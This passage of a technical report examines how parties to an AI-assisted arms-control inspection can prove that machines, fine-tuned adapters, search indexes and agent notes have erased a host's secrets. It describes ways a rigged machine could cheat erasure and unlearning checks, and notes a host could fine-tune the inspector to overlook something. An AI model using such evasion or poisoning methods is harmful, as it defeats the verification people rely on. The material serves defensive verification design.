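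If the host keeps all the equipment, its files never leave its site, and the inspecting party must decide how much the data it leaves behind matters. In Cankaya's design, the host's cluster receives a copy of every question, so burning the inspecting party's server wouldn't keep the questions secret. An inspecting party that uses an open-weight model and asks each question only once can settle for cutting the power and waiting an hour. If it brought private weights, it should destroy its flash chips before leaving. Those weights must also never reach the host's cluster, which rules out a comparison between clusters that all run the same private model.

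At a neutral site, both parties should stay through the hour without power, because the operator could search the machines as soon as the parties leave. The servers should have no disks. If the operator wants to use the same servers for several hosts, the parties should replace the firmware chips between hosts, because a rigged chip could carry one host's files into a session that another country's inspectors attend.

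## Making the machine prove its memory was overwritten

Both parties can watch someone unplug a machine, but they can't see an overwrite happen inside it, and a rigged machine can falsely report one. A *proof of secure erasure* tests the machine instead of relying on its report. One party, the *challenger*, has the machine fill its memory with agreed data and then asks for pieces of that data back. If the data takes up all the memory, the machine has no room to keep anything else.

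### Why nobody can prove a deletion in general

Copying ordinary data takes almost no effort and leaves no mark on the original. Suppose the inspector's machine deletes the host's 400 KB of files. Whatever questions the host then asks the machine, one that had saved a copy elsewhere could give exactly the same replies. Any proof of deletion therefore depends on an assumption about where a copy could be.

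Trujillo-Rasua (2019) formalized this argument in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*. Cryptographers usually assume an attacker who can read, block, change and send any message on the network. Trujillo-Rasua proved that no protocol can guarantee erasure against such an attacker, because the attacker can answer in the device's place. A protocol becomes possible if the attacker must stay some minimum distance from the challenger, however short.

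A proof of secure erasure therefore assumes that the challenger knows how much the machine can store, and that the machine gets no outside help during the test, or only help that arrives too late.

Quantum information is an exception, because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, and measuring it in one way destroys what another measurement would have shown. In 2020 the cryptographers Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this to design encryption with *certified deletion*. The recipient can measure the encrypted message in a way that allows decryption or in a way that produces a certificate of deletion. A recipient with a valid certificate can no longer decrypt the message, even if they get the key later. But a language model's weights, context and attention cache are ordinary bits that any machine can copy. Sending the host's files as quantum states wouldn't help, because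 the model has to read them as ordinary text before it can judge them.

### Fill, challenge, deadline

In the running example, the host wants to know that the inspecting party's server has kept nothing. The test has five steps:

1. The parties agree on how much memory the server has, and disconnect it from every other machine except the challenger's.
2. The server fills all its memory with data that the challenger sends, or that it computes from a short random number, the *seed*, which the challenger has just chosen.
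3. The challenger asks for the contents of one location, chosen at random, and starts a clock.
4. The server has to return the right contents before the deadline.
5. The challenger repeats steps 3 and 4 many times. One wrong or late answer fails the test.

A cheat who kept the host's files has to leave out part of the fill. When the challenger asks for a missing piece, the cheat can guess it, get it from another machine or recompute it. Nobody can guess 32 random bytes, so the deadline and the disconnected cables only have to stop the cheat from getting the piece elsewhere or recomputing it.

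The owner of the secret should issue the challenges, because the machine answering them has read the secret and could leak it in its answers. A million 32-byte answers add up to 32 MB, enough to carry the host's files 80 times over, but this does no harm if the answers go to the host. If the inspecting party wants to know that its questions are gone from the host's machine, it should issue the challenges to that machine.

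### From small devices to outside helpers

Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed the first such test in 2010, to clear malicious software out of small embedded devices before an update. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes how it works. The challenger sends random data as large as the device's memory, and the device replies with a keyed hash of all of it. The key is the last part of the data to arrive, so the device has to store everything before it can start the hash. The challenger can then check the whole memory from one short reply.

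An accomplice could receive the same data and compute the hash for the device. To prevent this, Perito and Tsudik proposed jamming the radios of all nearby devices except the one under test. Trujillo-Rasua objects that attackers can get around the jamming and that jamming may be illegal on some radio bands.

Sending so much data is also slow over a weak link. In 2011 Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs had the device compute the data that fills its memory from a short random number instead, but the computation grew with the square of the memory size. Karvelas and Kiayias reduced the computation in 2014 but could prove the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

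*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) contains the first proof of a limit on a cheating device's chances of passing when it has an outside helper. The helper can have unlimited memory and computing power, and can talk to the device before and between challenges. The only restriction is that it must be too far away to receive a challenge and return the answer before the deadline.

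In one version of their test, the challenger sends random data, as Perito and Tsudik's did. In another, the device computes its fill along a *graph*, a set of numbered points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each point has a *label*, which is the hash of its own number and the labels of the points with arrows leading to it:

label(n) = H(n, label(p₁), …, label(pₖ)).

Nobody can compute a label without first computing all the labels that lead to it. The device stores only labels that come at the end of long chains and overwrites the others as it goes. The graph needs a property called *depth-robustness*. Suppose the memory has room for μ labels but a cheat has kept only s of them. Then at least μ − s of the labels the challenger might ask for take a chain of γ or more hashes to rebuild, whichever labels the cheat kept. If the cheat can compute q hashes before the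 deadline, the test works as long as

q < γ.

A cheat who has kept a share s/μ of the labels passes r challenges with a probability of about (s/μ)ʳ. Bursuc and colleagues give the example of a device with 100 KB of memory, 6 KB of which holds malicious software. After 112 challenges, the software has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of having survived undetected, because 0.94¹¹² ≈ 0.00098. (Their working gives the cheat 95 KB for labels, but 112 challenges fits 94 KB.)

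Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, each about a metre from a laptop that set the challenges over Bluetooth. The table shows the best times for six of the protocols on two of the devices.

| Protocol | Share of memory erased | Allows for an outside helper | 2 KB on the F5529 | 8 KB on the CC2652 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | All, but without a formal proof | No | 2.9 s | 23.2 s |
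| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | All | No | 10.0 s | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | 1/32 | No | 16.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, data sent | 90% | Yes | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, graph | 90% | Yes | 31.1 s | 8.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, lighter graph | 90% | Yes | 18.3 s | 7.2 s |

Sending the data was faster than computing it on the F5529, which has a slow processor and a simple Bluetooth module. Computing it was faster on the CC2652, which has a faster processor and a more elaborate Bluetooth system. The 90% guarantee comes from using 71 challenges. Gil-Pons and colleagues say that guaranteeing 99% would take hundreds, which they consider inefficient.

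These tests measured the speed of honest devices. Gil-Pons and colleagues also erased only a fixed block of memory, because erasing larger blocks risked overwriting data that the running program needed. The program can't erase itself, and on one device the BLAKE3 hash function alone took up 24.7 KB, about twelve times the amount of memory erased in the test.

### Amodo Design's experiments

In 2026 the engineering company Amodo Design applied the graph method to AI hardware to stop a host from running undeclared AI work. A machine whose memory is full of agreed data has no room for a hidden model.

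Filling a server's memory is difficult because, as samdorey explains, the operating system gives each program only a simulated view of memory and may move part of the fill to swap. The wiping program therefore has to run inside the core of the operating system, and the system crashes if the program takes memory the core needs. Amodo practised on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, with an operating system stripped of everything the wipe didn't need, including the display drivers. The program overwrote more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory, as well as an attached drive.

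All the parts also have to be full at the same time, because a cheat could otherwise move hidden data from the part under test to one that has already passed. Sending 500 TB of random data to a full rack over a 400 Gb/s link would take two to three hours, so samdorey chose to compute the random data on the machines.

The next tests used a server with a 32-core AMD processor and Nvidia H200 GPUs. Filling 130 GiB of main memory takes about 4.4 billion 32-byte labels. The machine has to compute 9.1 trillion labels, about 2,084 for each one it keeps, because most are needed only as intermediate steps. At 40.9 million hashes per second, that takes about 61 hours.

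To save time, samdorey split the memory into chunks and gave each its own smaller graph. The amount of scaffolding per label grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the graph's size, so small graphs need less, and 32 processor threads can work on different chunks at once. But smaller graphs also have shorter chains, so the deadline limits how small they can be. samdorey assumed a round trip of 1 millisecond between the challenger and the server, in which a cheat can compute

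q = 40.9 million × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes.

This design requires the chain length γ to be a power of two, and the smallest one above 40,900 is 65,536. Each chunk then holds 65,536 labels, or 2 MiB, so the 130 GiB divides into 66,560 chunks. For GPU memory, where the test uses a different hash function, a chain length of 32,768 was enough.

| What the machine fills | Time | Where the figure comes from |
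|---|---|---|
| 130 GiB of main memory, as one graph | 61 hours | Calculated from the measured hash speed |
| All the main and GPU memory of a GB200 tray, in chunks | 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests on the H200 server |
| One 1 TB drive | 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| A GB200 system's 15 TB of drives | Over 24 hours | Scaled up from the 1 TB drive |

A GB200 tray is one of the flat servers that fill Nvidia's AI racks. The drive was slow because only a small part of it works at full speed. Its maker advertised 4,000 MB per second, but the speed fell to between 70 and 180 MiB per second after about 12 GiB. This is another reason to keep disks out of the audit room.

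The wipe times in the first version of the post didn't account for part of the requirement that every stored label be hard to rebuild. The figures above come from samdorey's later correction. The post doesn't yet give timings for the challenges or a method for wiping the memory in network switches.

The safety margin for main memory is a factor of 1.6, because rebuilding a missing label takes 65,536 hashes and a processor can compute only 40,900 before the deadline. Extra processor threads wouldn't help a cheat, since each hash in a chain needs the one before it, but a processor that computed single hashes more than 60% faster could rebuild the label in time. A shorter deadline would widen the margin. samdorey calls 1 millisecond a safe overestimate of the response time, since reading from memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast switches add only microseconds.

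A 1-millisecond deadline also does little against helpers. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in that time, so a helper up to 100 km away could in principle answer. Cankaya notes that servers, including those in the same room, can read each other's memory directly over the network in 1 to 2 microseconds, hundreds of times faster than the deadline. He wants the challenger either to detect such help by its timing or to disconnect the machines. The difference should be measurable in theory, because reading a server's own memory takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds, but he knows of no demonstration. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, built a related test that uses hashing speed to judge whether data is in a GPU's own memory. They call their measurements heuristic indicators, not proofs. In the audit room, both sides can unplug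 the cables and confirm this by sight.

### How many challenges it takes

If a cheat has left out a fraction f of the fill, each random challenge has a chance f of hitting a missing piece. The chance that n challenges hit at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ,

which reaches 95% when n is about 3/f. The table applies this to 130 GiB of memory and allows 1 millisecond for each challenge.

| What the cheat keeps | Size | Challenges for 95% confidence | Time |
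|---|---|---|---|
| A model with 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 26 | Under a second |
| One layer of the attention cache | 410 MB | 1,000 | 1 second |
| The host's files | 400 KB | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| The host's files, compressed | 210 KB | 2 million | 33 minutes |
| The 40 questions | 12 KB | 35 million | 10 hours |
| One encryption key | 32 bytes | 13 billion | 5 months |

Amodo's test was designed to catch hidden models, which takes a few dozen challenges. Catching hidden text takes tens of thousands of times as many. The challenger could speed this up by asking for many labels at once, but Bursuc and colleagues' proof covers one label per challenge.

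The challenger also has to know the right answers. To check 26 labels, it computes at most 26 of the 66,560 chunks. But a million random challenges hit each chunk about 16 times on average, so the challenger has to compute the whole fill. It can do this beforehand and keep only the answers it needs.

When the machine can compute the labels, the challenger must be able to ask for the same one twice. If the challenger asked for each of the 4.4 billion labels exactly once, a cheating machine could discard each label after returning it. After the first 65,536 answers, it would have enough free space to recompute a whole chunk and restore the one label it had left out. The chance that the challenger would have asked for that label by then is only about 1 in 67,000.

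The table also assumes that a cheat makes room by leaving out whole labels. Bursuc and colleagues prove that a cheat can't do better than this if it never guesses. For a cheat that may compute anything, their theorem counts each stored label as only

w − log₂ m − log₂ q bits,

where w is the length of a label in bits and m is the number of labels. With Amodo's figures, this is 256 − 32 − 15 = 209 bits, so the theorem leaves open the possibility that a cheat could keep about 18% of the memory for itself. It doesn't show how, and there may be no way to do it. When the challenger sends random data instead, the proof loses only about one bit per label, but over 130 GiB that still comes to 545 MB. To detect 400 KB, the proven result requires as many challenges as for a single key.

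### The gigabyte that no challenge reaches

The test can't cover the memory that holds the wiping program, the operating system and the GPU drivers, however many challenges it uses. This memory, up to 1 GiB, is too small to hold a useful part of a 16 GB model, but it could hold 2,700 copies of the host's files. Even the roughly 100 MB left unchecked on the Raspberry Pi could hold 250 copies. The test can therefore be good enough to rule out hidden model weights but not hidden text.

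Including the operating system in the test wouldn't prove the files were gone, even though both sides know exactly what the system should contain. Program code compresses well, often to half its size, so a cheat could store the compressed version, expand each piece when the challenger asked for it, and keep the files in the space this freed. Wiping the memory in two stages wouldn't work either. If the program wiped everything else, moved into the clean area and then wiped its old location, it could carry the files with it.

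A smaller program would leave less room. In Gil-Pons and colleagues' tests, the code for receiving random data and returning pieces of it took only 312 to 416 bytes, not counting the Bluetooth software. It needed no hash function, because the device did no computing. A server could probably start a similarly bare program without an operating system, but so far reaching the GPU memory also requires Nvidia's large drivers.

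### Storage that nobody declared

Passing the test shows that a machine can store at least 130 GiB. It doesn't show that the machine can't store 131, and the host's files would fit in the difference. The parties have to find any extra storage by examining the hardware:

- **Undeclared chips.** A memory module sold as 64 GB could contain 128 GB, and a circuit board could have an additional chip under a heat sink. A rigged machine would use the declared memory to pass the test and keep the files in the rest.
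- **Error-correction bits.** Server memory typically stores 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data. For 130 GiB of data, the check bits take up another 16 GiB, enough for more than 40,000 copies of the files. Ordinary programs can't write to them, but a rigged memory controller could, and it would still return the right data to the challenger.
- **Processor caches.** The caches of a large server processor can hold 100 MB or more. The fill has to cover them too, or the files could stay there while the challenger tests the main memory.
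- **Firmware.** The fill doesn't reach firmware chips or a drive's spare flash blocks, and Cankaya lists leftover capacity of this kind as an open question.

Software can't detect a memory chip designed to hide from it. The parties could X-ray the boards or, as in arms control, pick a server at random, take it apart and count its memory chips.

### Closing the gap

The audit room allows a stricter test because it has few machines and the parties can cut them off from all outside help. Amodo computed the fill on the machines because sending it to a full rack would take hours. At the same 400 Gb/s, sending enough data to fill the 640 GB of GPU memory in one eight-GPU server would take 13 seconds, and filling 2 TB of main memory would take another 40.

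The parties could then return to Perito and Tsudik's method. The host sends random data that fills the server, followed by a key, and the server returns one keyed hash of everything. Leaving out even 32 bytes would change the hash, and a disconnected server can't recover data it never stored. The host doesn't need to store the data, because it can generate the data from a seed. The seed must stay secret until the test is over, or the server could store it instead of the data.

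Each server needs its own random data. The splitters in Cankaya's room send the same input to all three clusters, which would let three connected servers each store a third of the data and use the rest of their memory for something else. Perito and Tsudik gave only an informal argument for their method, and nobody appears to have tried it on a GPU server, so the parties would want a formal proof and adversarial testing before relying on it.

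The keyed hash covers small secrets in the memory that the data reaches. The last gigabyte, which the data does not reach, would still hold the operating system and drivers, and possibly the host's files. That gigabyte and the error-correction bits are both ordinary DRAM, so the hour without power erases them.

The test is still worth running before cutting the power, in case a module keeps its contents without power. If random data has filled the module, anyone who steals it will find only that data. The files could then survive only in permanent storage that the random data didn't reach, such as firmware chips, which the parties can replace or burn, or chips that neither side knows about.

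## Erasing what the inspector learned: fine-tuned weights and saved notes

So far the inspector has only read the host's files, so clearing its context window and attention cache removes all its information about the host. Reading the files is enough in the running example because they total 100,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 accepts about 128,000 at once. A repository of five million tokens wouldn't fit. The host may also have written its code in a private programming language that no public model has seen. And if the parties hold an inspection every year, the inspecting party will want to build on the last visit.

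The inspector could keep notes and look them up later, or the parties could fine-tune it on the host's material. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) explain in *How LoRA Remembers?* that fine-tuning is appealing because a model with the material in its weights doesn't need it in the context window, where space is limited and longer text requires more computation.

Engineers rarely retrain all the weights. They usually freeze the model and train an adapter, most often with a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Each layer of a model multiplies its input by large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin ones:

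W + B × A.

If W has d₁ rows and d₂ columns, B has d₁ rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d₂ columns. The *rank* r is a small number such as 16, so the adapter needs only r × (d₁ + d₂) new numbers for each matrix.

### How much an adapter remembers

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on sequences of random tokens, each containing 704 bits of information. Random tokens can't be predicted, so a model that can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits must have stored the difference. On a very small model, the LoRA adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 when all the model's weights were retrained. On models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, the adapters stored 2 to 2.5 bits per trained weight, and the amount was still rising when training stopped.

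The 70-billion-weight Llama has 80 layers, and the rows and columns of the matrices in each layer add up to 161,792. A rank-16 adapter on all of them therefore has

16 × 161,792 × 80 ≈ 207 million numbers,

or 414 MB at 2 bytes each. The table assumes that 2 bits per number also holds for a model this large, which Tan and colleagues did not test.

| What the parties trained | Size | Data it could hold | Copies that fit in the gigabyte that escapes wiping |
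|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 26 MB | 3.2 MB | 41 |
| Rank-16 adapter | 414 MB | 52 MB | 2 |
| All the weights | 140 GB | 17.5 GB | 0 |

Even the rank-1 adapter has room for eight times the host's 400 KB. Ordinary training uses little of this room to store things the model could work out anyway. When Tan and colleagues trained an adapter on 2,000 addition problems, it stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples, or about a tenth of a bit each.

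Secrets are different because the model can't work them out. In another test, Tan and colleagues hid random eight-digit numbers among 2,000 training examples and trained a model on the set in three passes. Before training, the chance of guessing a number correctly was about 1 in 90 million. After training, it was typically 1 in 4 million if the number appeared once, about 1 in 180 if it appeared four times, and about 1 in 6 if it appeared sixteen times. A password that recurs throughout the host's code is therefore at much greater risk than one that appears in a single file.

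Tan and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the trainer only marks the model's own answers right or wrong. The adapter stored none of the secrets, because the model almost never guessed one. Parties who must train an inspector could therefore mark its verdicts instead of training it to reproduce the files. But an inspector often quotes the files while it reasons. If it quotes a password before reaching a correct verdict, the training might reinforce the password too, though nobody has tested this.

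These figures measure what an adapter stores, not what an attacker can extract. Xu and colleagues measured recall directly by training adapters on two 8-billion-weight models to recite a phone book, then counting how often the model gave the exact number for a name.

| Rank of the adapter | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 85% | 38% |
| 64 | 100% | 59% |

A training method that concentrates on the tokens the model still gets wrong raised Llama's last figure to 100%. Xu and colleagues were trying to make the models memorise, and they supplied the name each time, so an attacker would usually recover less from an inspector trained for another purpose. But their test allowed only one attempt, and a single wrong token often spoiled the rest of the answer. An attacker who holds the adapter could go back and try the second most likely token. *Differentiation-Based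 Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) describes a more ambitious attack that aims to recover enough of the fine-tuning data to train a copy of the model.

### Removing the influence from the weights

*Machine unlearning* changes a trained model so that certain training data no longer influences it, without retraining the model from scratch. An inspecting party might want to use it to remove only the host's secrets from an inspector, keeping the inspector's general skill with the host's programming language. The host would want proof that the secrets were gone.

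*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains why the weights can't supply this proof. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on the average correction from a small batch of examples. Different batches can give nearly identical averages, so training with or without the host's files could produce practically the same weights. An outsider who looks only at the weights can't tell which happened. The paper concludes that the owner has to give auditable evidence of the unlearning procedure itself.

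The host may care more about whether anyone can extract the files from the weights than about the weights' history. But a failed attempt to extract a file shows only that one attack failed.

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, divides the existing checks into those that test a model's answers and those that examine its parameters. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed that a model's owner can easily fool the checks on answers. They faked unlearning in image classifiers in two ways. To fake forgetting a whole category of images, they retrained only the last layer, which made the model give confused answers but left the rest of it unchanged. To fake forgetting particular images, they left the model alone and put a filter in front of it that recognised those images and returned answers borrowed from images the model had never seen.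 The fakes fooled the checks 97.0% and 97.7% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues then built a check that compares the model's internal activity before and after the supposed unlearning. It was right in 98.9% of cases for categories and 94.9% for particular images, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes. However, it needs software that reports the internal activity accurately, which a rigged machine would not do. It also needs the forgotten data and the model from before the unlearning, so the parties to an inspection would have to keep the weights they want to erase until the check was over. Even a successful check covers only one copy of the model and can't rule out another.

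### Reloading the original

If the parties discard the trained weights and reload the original model, they don't have to determine what the weights have forgotten, because the original was never trained on the host's files. They hash the 140 GB they loaded and compare the result with the value they agreed on before the session.

A matching hash shows which weights the machine has now, but not that the trained ones are gone. It shows even less with LoRA, because the adapter is separate and the original weights never change, so their hash would match before, during and after the training. If the parties had retrained all the weights, a rigged machine could still load the clean model and keep the trained one elsewhere.

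This step therefore depends on wiping the hardware. The rank-16 adapter is about the size of one layer of the attention cache, so roughly 1,000 random challenges would expose a copy left in the memory that a proof of secure erasure can reach. The gigabyte that the proof can't reach could still hold two copies until the parties cut the power. Training programs also commonly save their progress to disk in case of a crash, which is another reason to use servers without disks.

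The adapter is about 1,000 times larger than the host's text, so any erasure procedure strict enough to rule out a hidden copy of the text also rules out a hidden copy of the adapter. This assumes the parties know about every file the training program wrote.

### Forbidding learning

The parties can also make the weights read-only and restart the inspector for each session, which is the stateless design that Shumailov and colleagues call for. The inspector then can't use what it learned about the host in earlier sessions, but the parties can partly compensate for that.

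They can train the inspector before the session on public or invented code, so it learns nothing secret from the training. If the host's programming language is private, the manual can go into the context window along with the files. For repeat visits, the inspecting party can keep the host's signed list of file hashes. A file whose hash matches last year's hasn't changed, so the inspector can concentrate on the others. The host has to accept that the two lists together reveal how many files it has changed.

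### Notes, summaries and search indexes

An inspector with five million tokens to read must take notes even if it is never fine-tuned. If the parties erase everything at the end of the session, the notes are no harder to erase than the files. Erasure is harder when they want to delete some notes and keep the rest, for example because the host has withdrawn one file but agreed that the inspector may remember the others.

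To find passages in a large text, an agent usually builds a *search index*. A small model turns each passage into a list of several hundred numbers, called an *embedding*, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, put 5,000 Wikipedia records into each of three popular index programs and deleted 500. ChromaDB only marked the records as deleted, and all 500 embeddings were still in its file. The type of index they tested in FAISS has no way to delete anything. They couldn't read Weaviate's file format, but its files grew after the deletion.

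They then used a public tool, Vec2Text, to turn deleted embeddings back into text. It recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places from 98 biographies of living people, but almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, probably because it had not been trained on similar text. It might do as badly on source code until somebody trained a version for code. Encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key cut the recovery to zero. But when Chakraborttii and colleagues deleted the key from an ordinary SQLite database, the key, like the embeddings, remained recoverable.

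In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) claim that a deleted record still influences searches. In 270 trials, none of the databases returned a deleted record, but the top five results changed after the deletion. This is weak evidence because the deleted record had been the top result, so another record had to take its place, while the records they deleted for comparison had never been in the top five. Rebuilding the whole index didn't remove the shift, as one would expect if the shift came from the record's absence and not from a trace of it.

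Asking an agent to forget works badly. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget something from a long invented conversation. To pass, a system had to drop the information, withstand trick questions about it, keep unrelated facts and still learn new ones. The best system passed two of the 135 tests, and most passed none. Some saved the request as another message, and others deleted facts the request hadn't mentioned.

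Saved notes can also undo unlearning. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), one unlearning method lowered a model's score on questions about the forgotten material to 16.8%, but the score rose to 30.1% when the agent could also use its saved memory. For another model, the average rise was small. Parties who remove something from the weights therefore have to remove it from the notes too.

### Forgetting everything derived from a file

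The hardest notes to delete are those the model wrote from other notes. Ameur and colleagues built a system called LinEra for this problem. It encrypts every item with its own key, and calculates a note's key from the keys of everything the model had in view when it wrote the note:

key(note) = H(key(source 1), …, key(source n), F(S, note)).

H works like a hash, S is a master secret, and F(S, note) is a value the system calculates from S for each item. For an original item such as a file, the key is F(S, file).

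Suppose the inspector summarises files A and B, then writes a conclusion from the summary and file C. If the host withdraws A, the system replaces S with a version that can calculate F for every item except A. Nobody can then work out the keys to A, the summary or the conclusion, so even forgotten backups of them are unreadable. B and C remain readable.

This replacement is possible because S is the root of a tree of hashes with the items' values at its tips. To forget A, the system deletes the root and every branch on the path to A. It keeps the side branches, at most 32 of them, which lead to every tip except A.

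Ameur and colleagues planted 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations. A model with 7 billion weights took notes on the conversations, and then the user asked the system to forget the secrets. The attacker had every file and the keys that remained after the request.

| What the system does when asked to forget | Secrets of which something leaked, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Marks the message as deleted | 70 |
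| Destroys the message's own key | 67 |
| Destroys a key shared by a group of messages and re-encrypts the others | 67 |
| LinEra, counting only the three most similar texts as sources | 13 |
| LinEra, counting everything the model saw as a source | 0 |

Destroying the message's key did so little because the model had already copied 60 of the 71 secrets word for word into its notes. In mem0, deleting the notes as well doesn't erase the secrets, because its history table keeps the deleted text. In a small test, mem0 wrote 11 notes and the user deleted the three that matched the request, but all three secrets were still in mem0's files.

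LinEra's drawback is that it also destroys notes that merely shared a context window with the forgotten item. If a share p of the messages is to go and the model saw f messages when it wrote a note, the note survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)ᶠ.

With p = 1%, the chance that a note survives is 96% if it was written from four messages and 37% if it was written from a hundred. In the test, forgetting 1% of the messages destroyed 73% of the notes when the model had summarised whole conversations with earlier summaries in view, but 3.8% when it had worked through four messages at a time. The smaller portions also led to better answers. Rewriting the lost notes from the surviving messages restored the quality of the answers.

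Ameur and colleagues assume that the attacker obtains the master secret only after the system has replaced it. They exclude the model's weights, the contents of memory at the moment of forgetting and copies made earlier. In a sealed inspection, a party that rigged the machine could copy the master secret on the first day. LinEra would therefore protect the host against someone who later stole a disk or a backup, but not against the inspecting party's own hardware. At the end of a session, the parties can destroy the master secret and cut the power, so they need LinEra only for notes that must be kept after the session.

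### When to train inside the room

The parties should start with an inspector that can't learn, and let it keep notes during the session if the files don't fit in its context window. Before they consider training it on the host's files, they should rehearse with an inspector already trained on public material. The rehearsal should use an invented repository that resembles the host's and for which they know the correct answers.

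Fine-tuning is worth considering only if it makes a large difference in the rehearsal. In the earlier example of 10,000 hosts, the inspector rightly accused 180 and wrongly accused 196. If fine-tuning cut the false accusation rate from 2% to 1%, the inspector would wrongly accuse 98, and 65% of its accusations would be right instead of 48%. That could justify the trouble, but a cut from 2% to 1.9% would not.

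Fine-tuning also adds problems that wiping doesn't solve. The host supplies the training material and could use it to teach the inspector to overlook something. The trained inspector is a new model that neither side has tested. If three clusters have to produce identical answers, they also have to train identically, and a rounding difference in one step affects every later step.

If the parties accept these problems, they should train only an adapter, mark verdicts where they can, keep the training program from writing to disk, and erase the adapter in the same session rather than save it for the next visit. An adapter that can hold 52 MB needs the same protection as the host's files for as long as it exists, and training a new one takes only computing time.

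## Keeping records for disputes without keeping the secrets

Once the parties have wiped the machines, a signed one-word answer may be all that remains of a session. If that answer is "false", neither side has enough evidence to support its case. In the earlier example of 10,000 hosts, 196 of the 376 that the inspector accused were honest, and an honest host needs evidence to clear itself. A host that did cheat can blame a fault in the machine, and other governments can't tell which side is right.

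A complete record would settle such disputes, but it would also preserve the secrets the inspection is meant to protect. It would contain the inspecting party's 40 questions and the host's files, which the inspector quotes while it reasons. Someone would have to guard it for years.

The parties can get most of the benefit of a full record by storing the session's inputs separately. The host keeps its files and the inspecting party keeps its questions, while both keep hashes of what went into the session and signed copies of the answers. If someone contests an answer, the two sides bring the files and questions back to the sealed room, run the inspector again and erase the machines again.

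Cankaya's data-centre checks work this way, and a later check can use newer inspection software than existed at the time. A cheater would have to anticipate what future software might notice. Re-running a check with a better inspector amounts to a new inspection of old evidence, so the parties should agree in advance whether to allow it.

### Disputes that hashes can settle

If the host swaps an incriminating test log for a clean one after the verdict, the new file won't match the signed list of hashes. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) analyses this check for chains of AI agents and notes that it doesn't work if both record-keepers collude on a false story. Two rival states have little reason to do that. Losing the file wouldn't help the host either, since a missing file also fails the check.

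Rowstron's prototype creates such records as it runs. The host's software stores every message in a private *evidence locker*, which the host opens only when it has to, for example in court. The signed running hash starts from the hash of the file list, which ties the exchange to those exact files. The signature on each answer also covers the question, so the host can't later deny that the inspector answered "false" to question 23, and the inspecting party can't change the question.

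A signature shows who signed a record, but the record can still be false. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording what AI agents do, acknowledges that anyone who holds the signing key can produce a valid record of events that never happened. Each side should therefore sign the record with its own key and keep its own copy.

The parties may also have to convince outsiders. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) compares five ways of storing a log's hash with someone else. In its tests, only a public blockchain let a neutral party check the log without an intermediary chosen in advance. Treaty members can choose an intermediary in advance, so they could store the hash with the treaty's secretariat instead. The files themselves stay private, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends for sensitive records. Short files are as easy to guess from their hashes as one-word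 verdicts, so the host should add random data to each file before hashing it and keep that data with the file.

### Getting the same answer twice

A re-run settles a dispute only if an honest re-run reproduces the original. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) assumes that it won't, because the same AI agent may produce different output the second time. The paper calls for tamper-proof logs of what agents do, so its guarantee covers only what the logs recorded at the time.

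That is too pessimistic for an open model on known hardware. In June, Cankaya (2026) showed in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the rounding differences described earlier are almost always predictable from five recorded facts: the type of chip, the exact weights in the number format used, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and the batch size (how many requests the chip processes together) at each step.

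Language models also choose words partly at random, so the parties have to record the sampling settings and random seed too, or make the model always pick the most likely word.

Cankaya ran unmodified software on Nvidia GPUs and compared the models' internal numbers or word probabilities bit by bit.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ten runs on each of seven GPUs | Identical on each GPU, and between the H100 and H200; different between most chip generations |
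| Qwen3 30B, GLM-4.6 and a small DeepSeek coding model | Repeated runs on about 120,000 tokens, with several GPUs sharing the work | Identical |
| Qwen3 8B, compressed | Repeated runs with two alternative GPU routines | Identical with one routine, different with the other |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, compressed | Repeated runs | Different |

The failures came from routines in which many threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. The parties can avoid the failures by choosing the number format and routine carefully. The 120,000-token tests are encouraging for the running example, where the inspector reads 100,000 tokens, although Cankaya used different models. Two GPUs of the same type also gave identical results, so the parties can destroy a server and still re-run the session on another with the same type of GPU.

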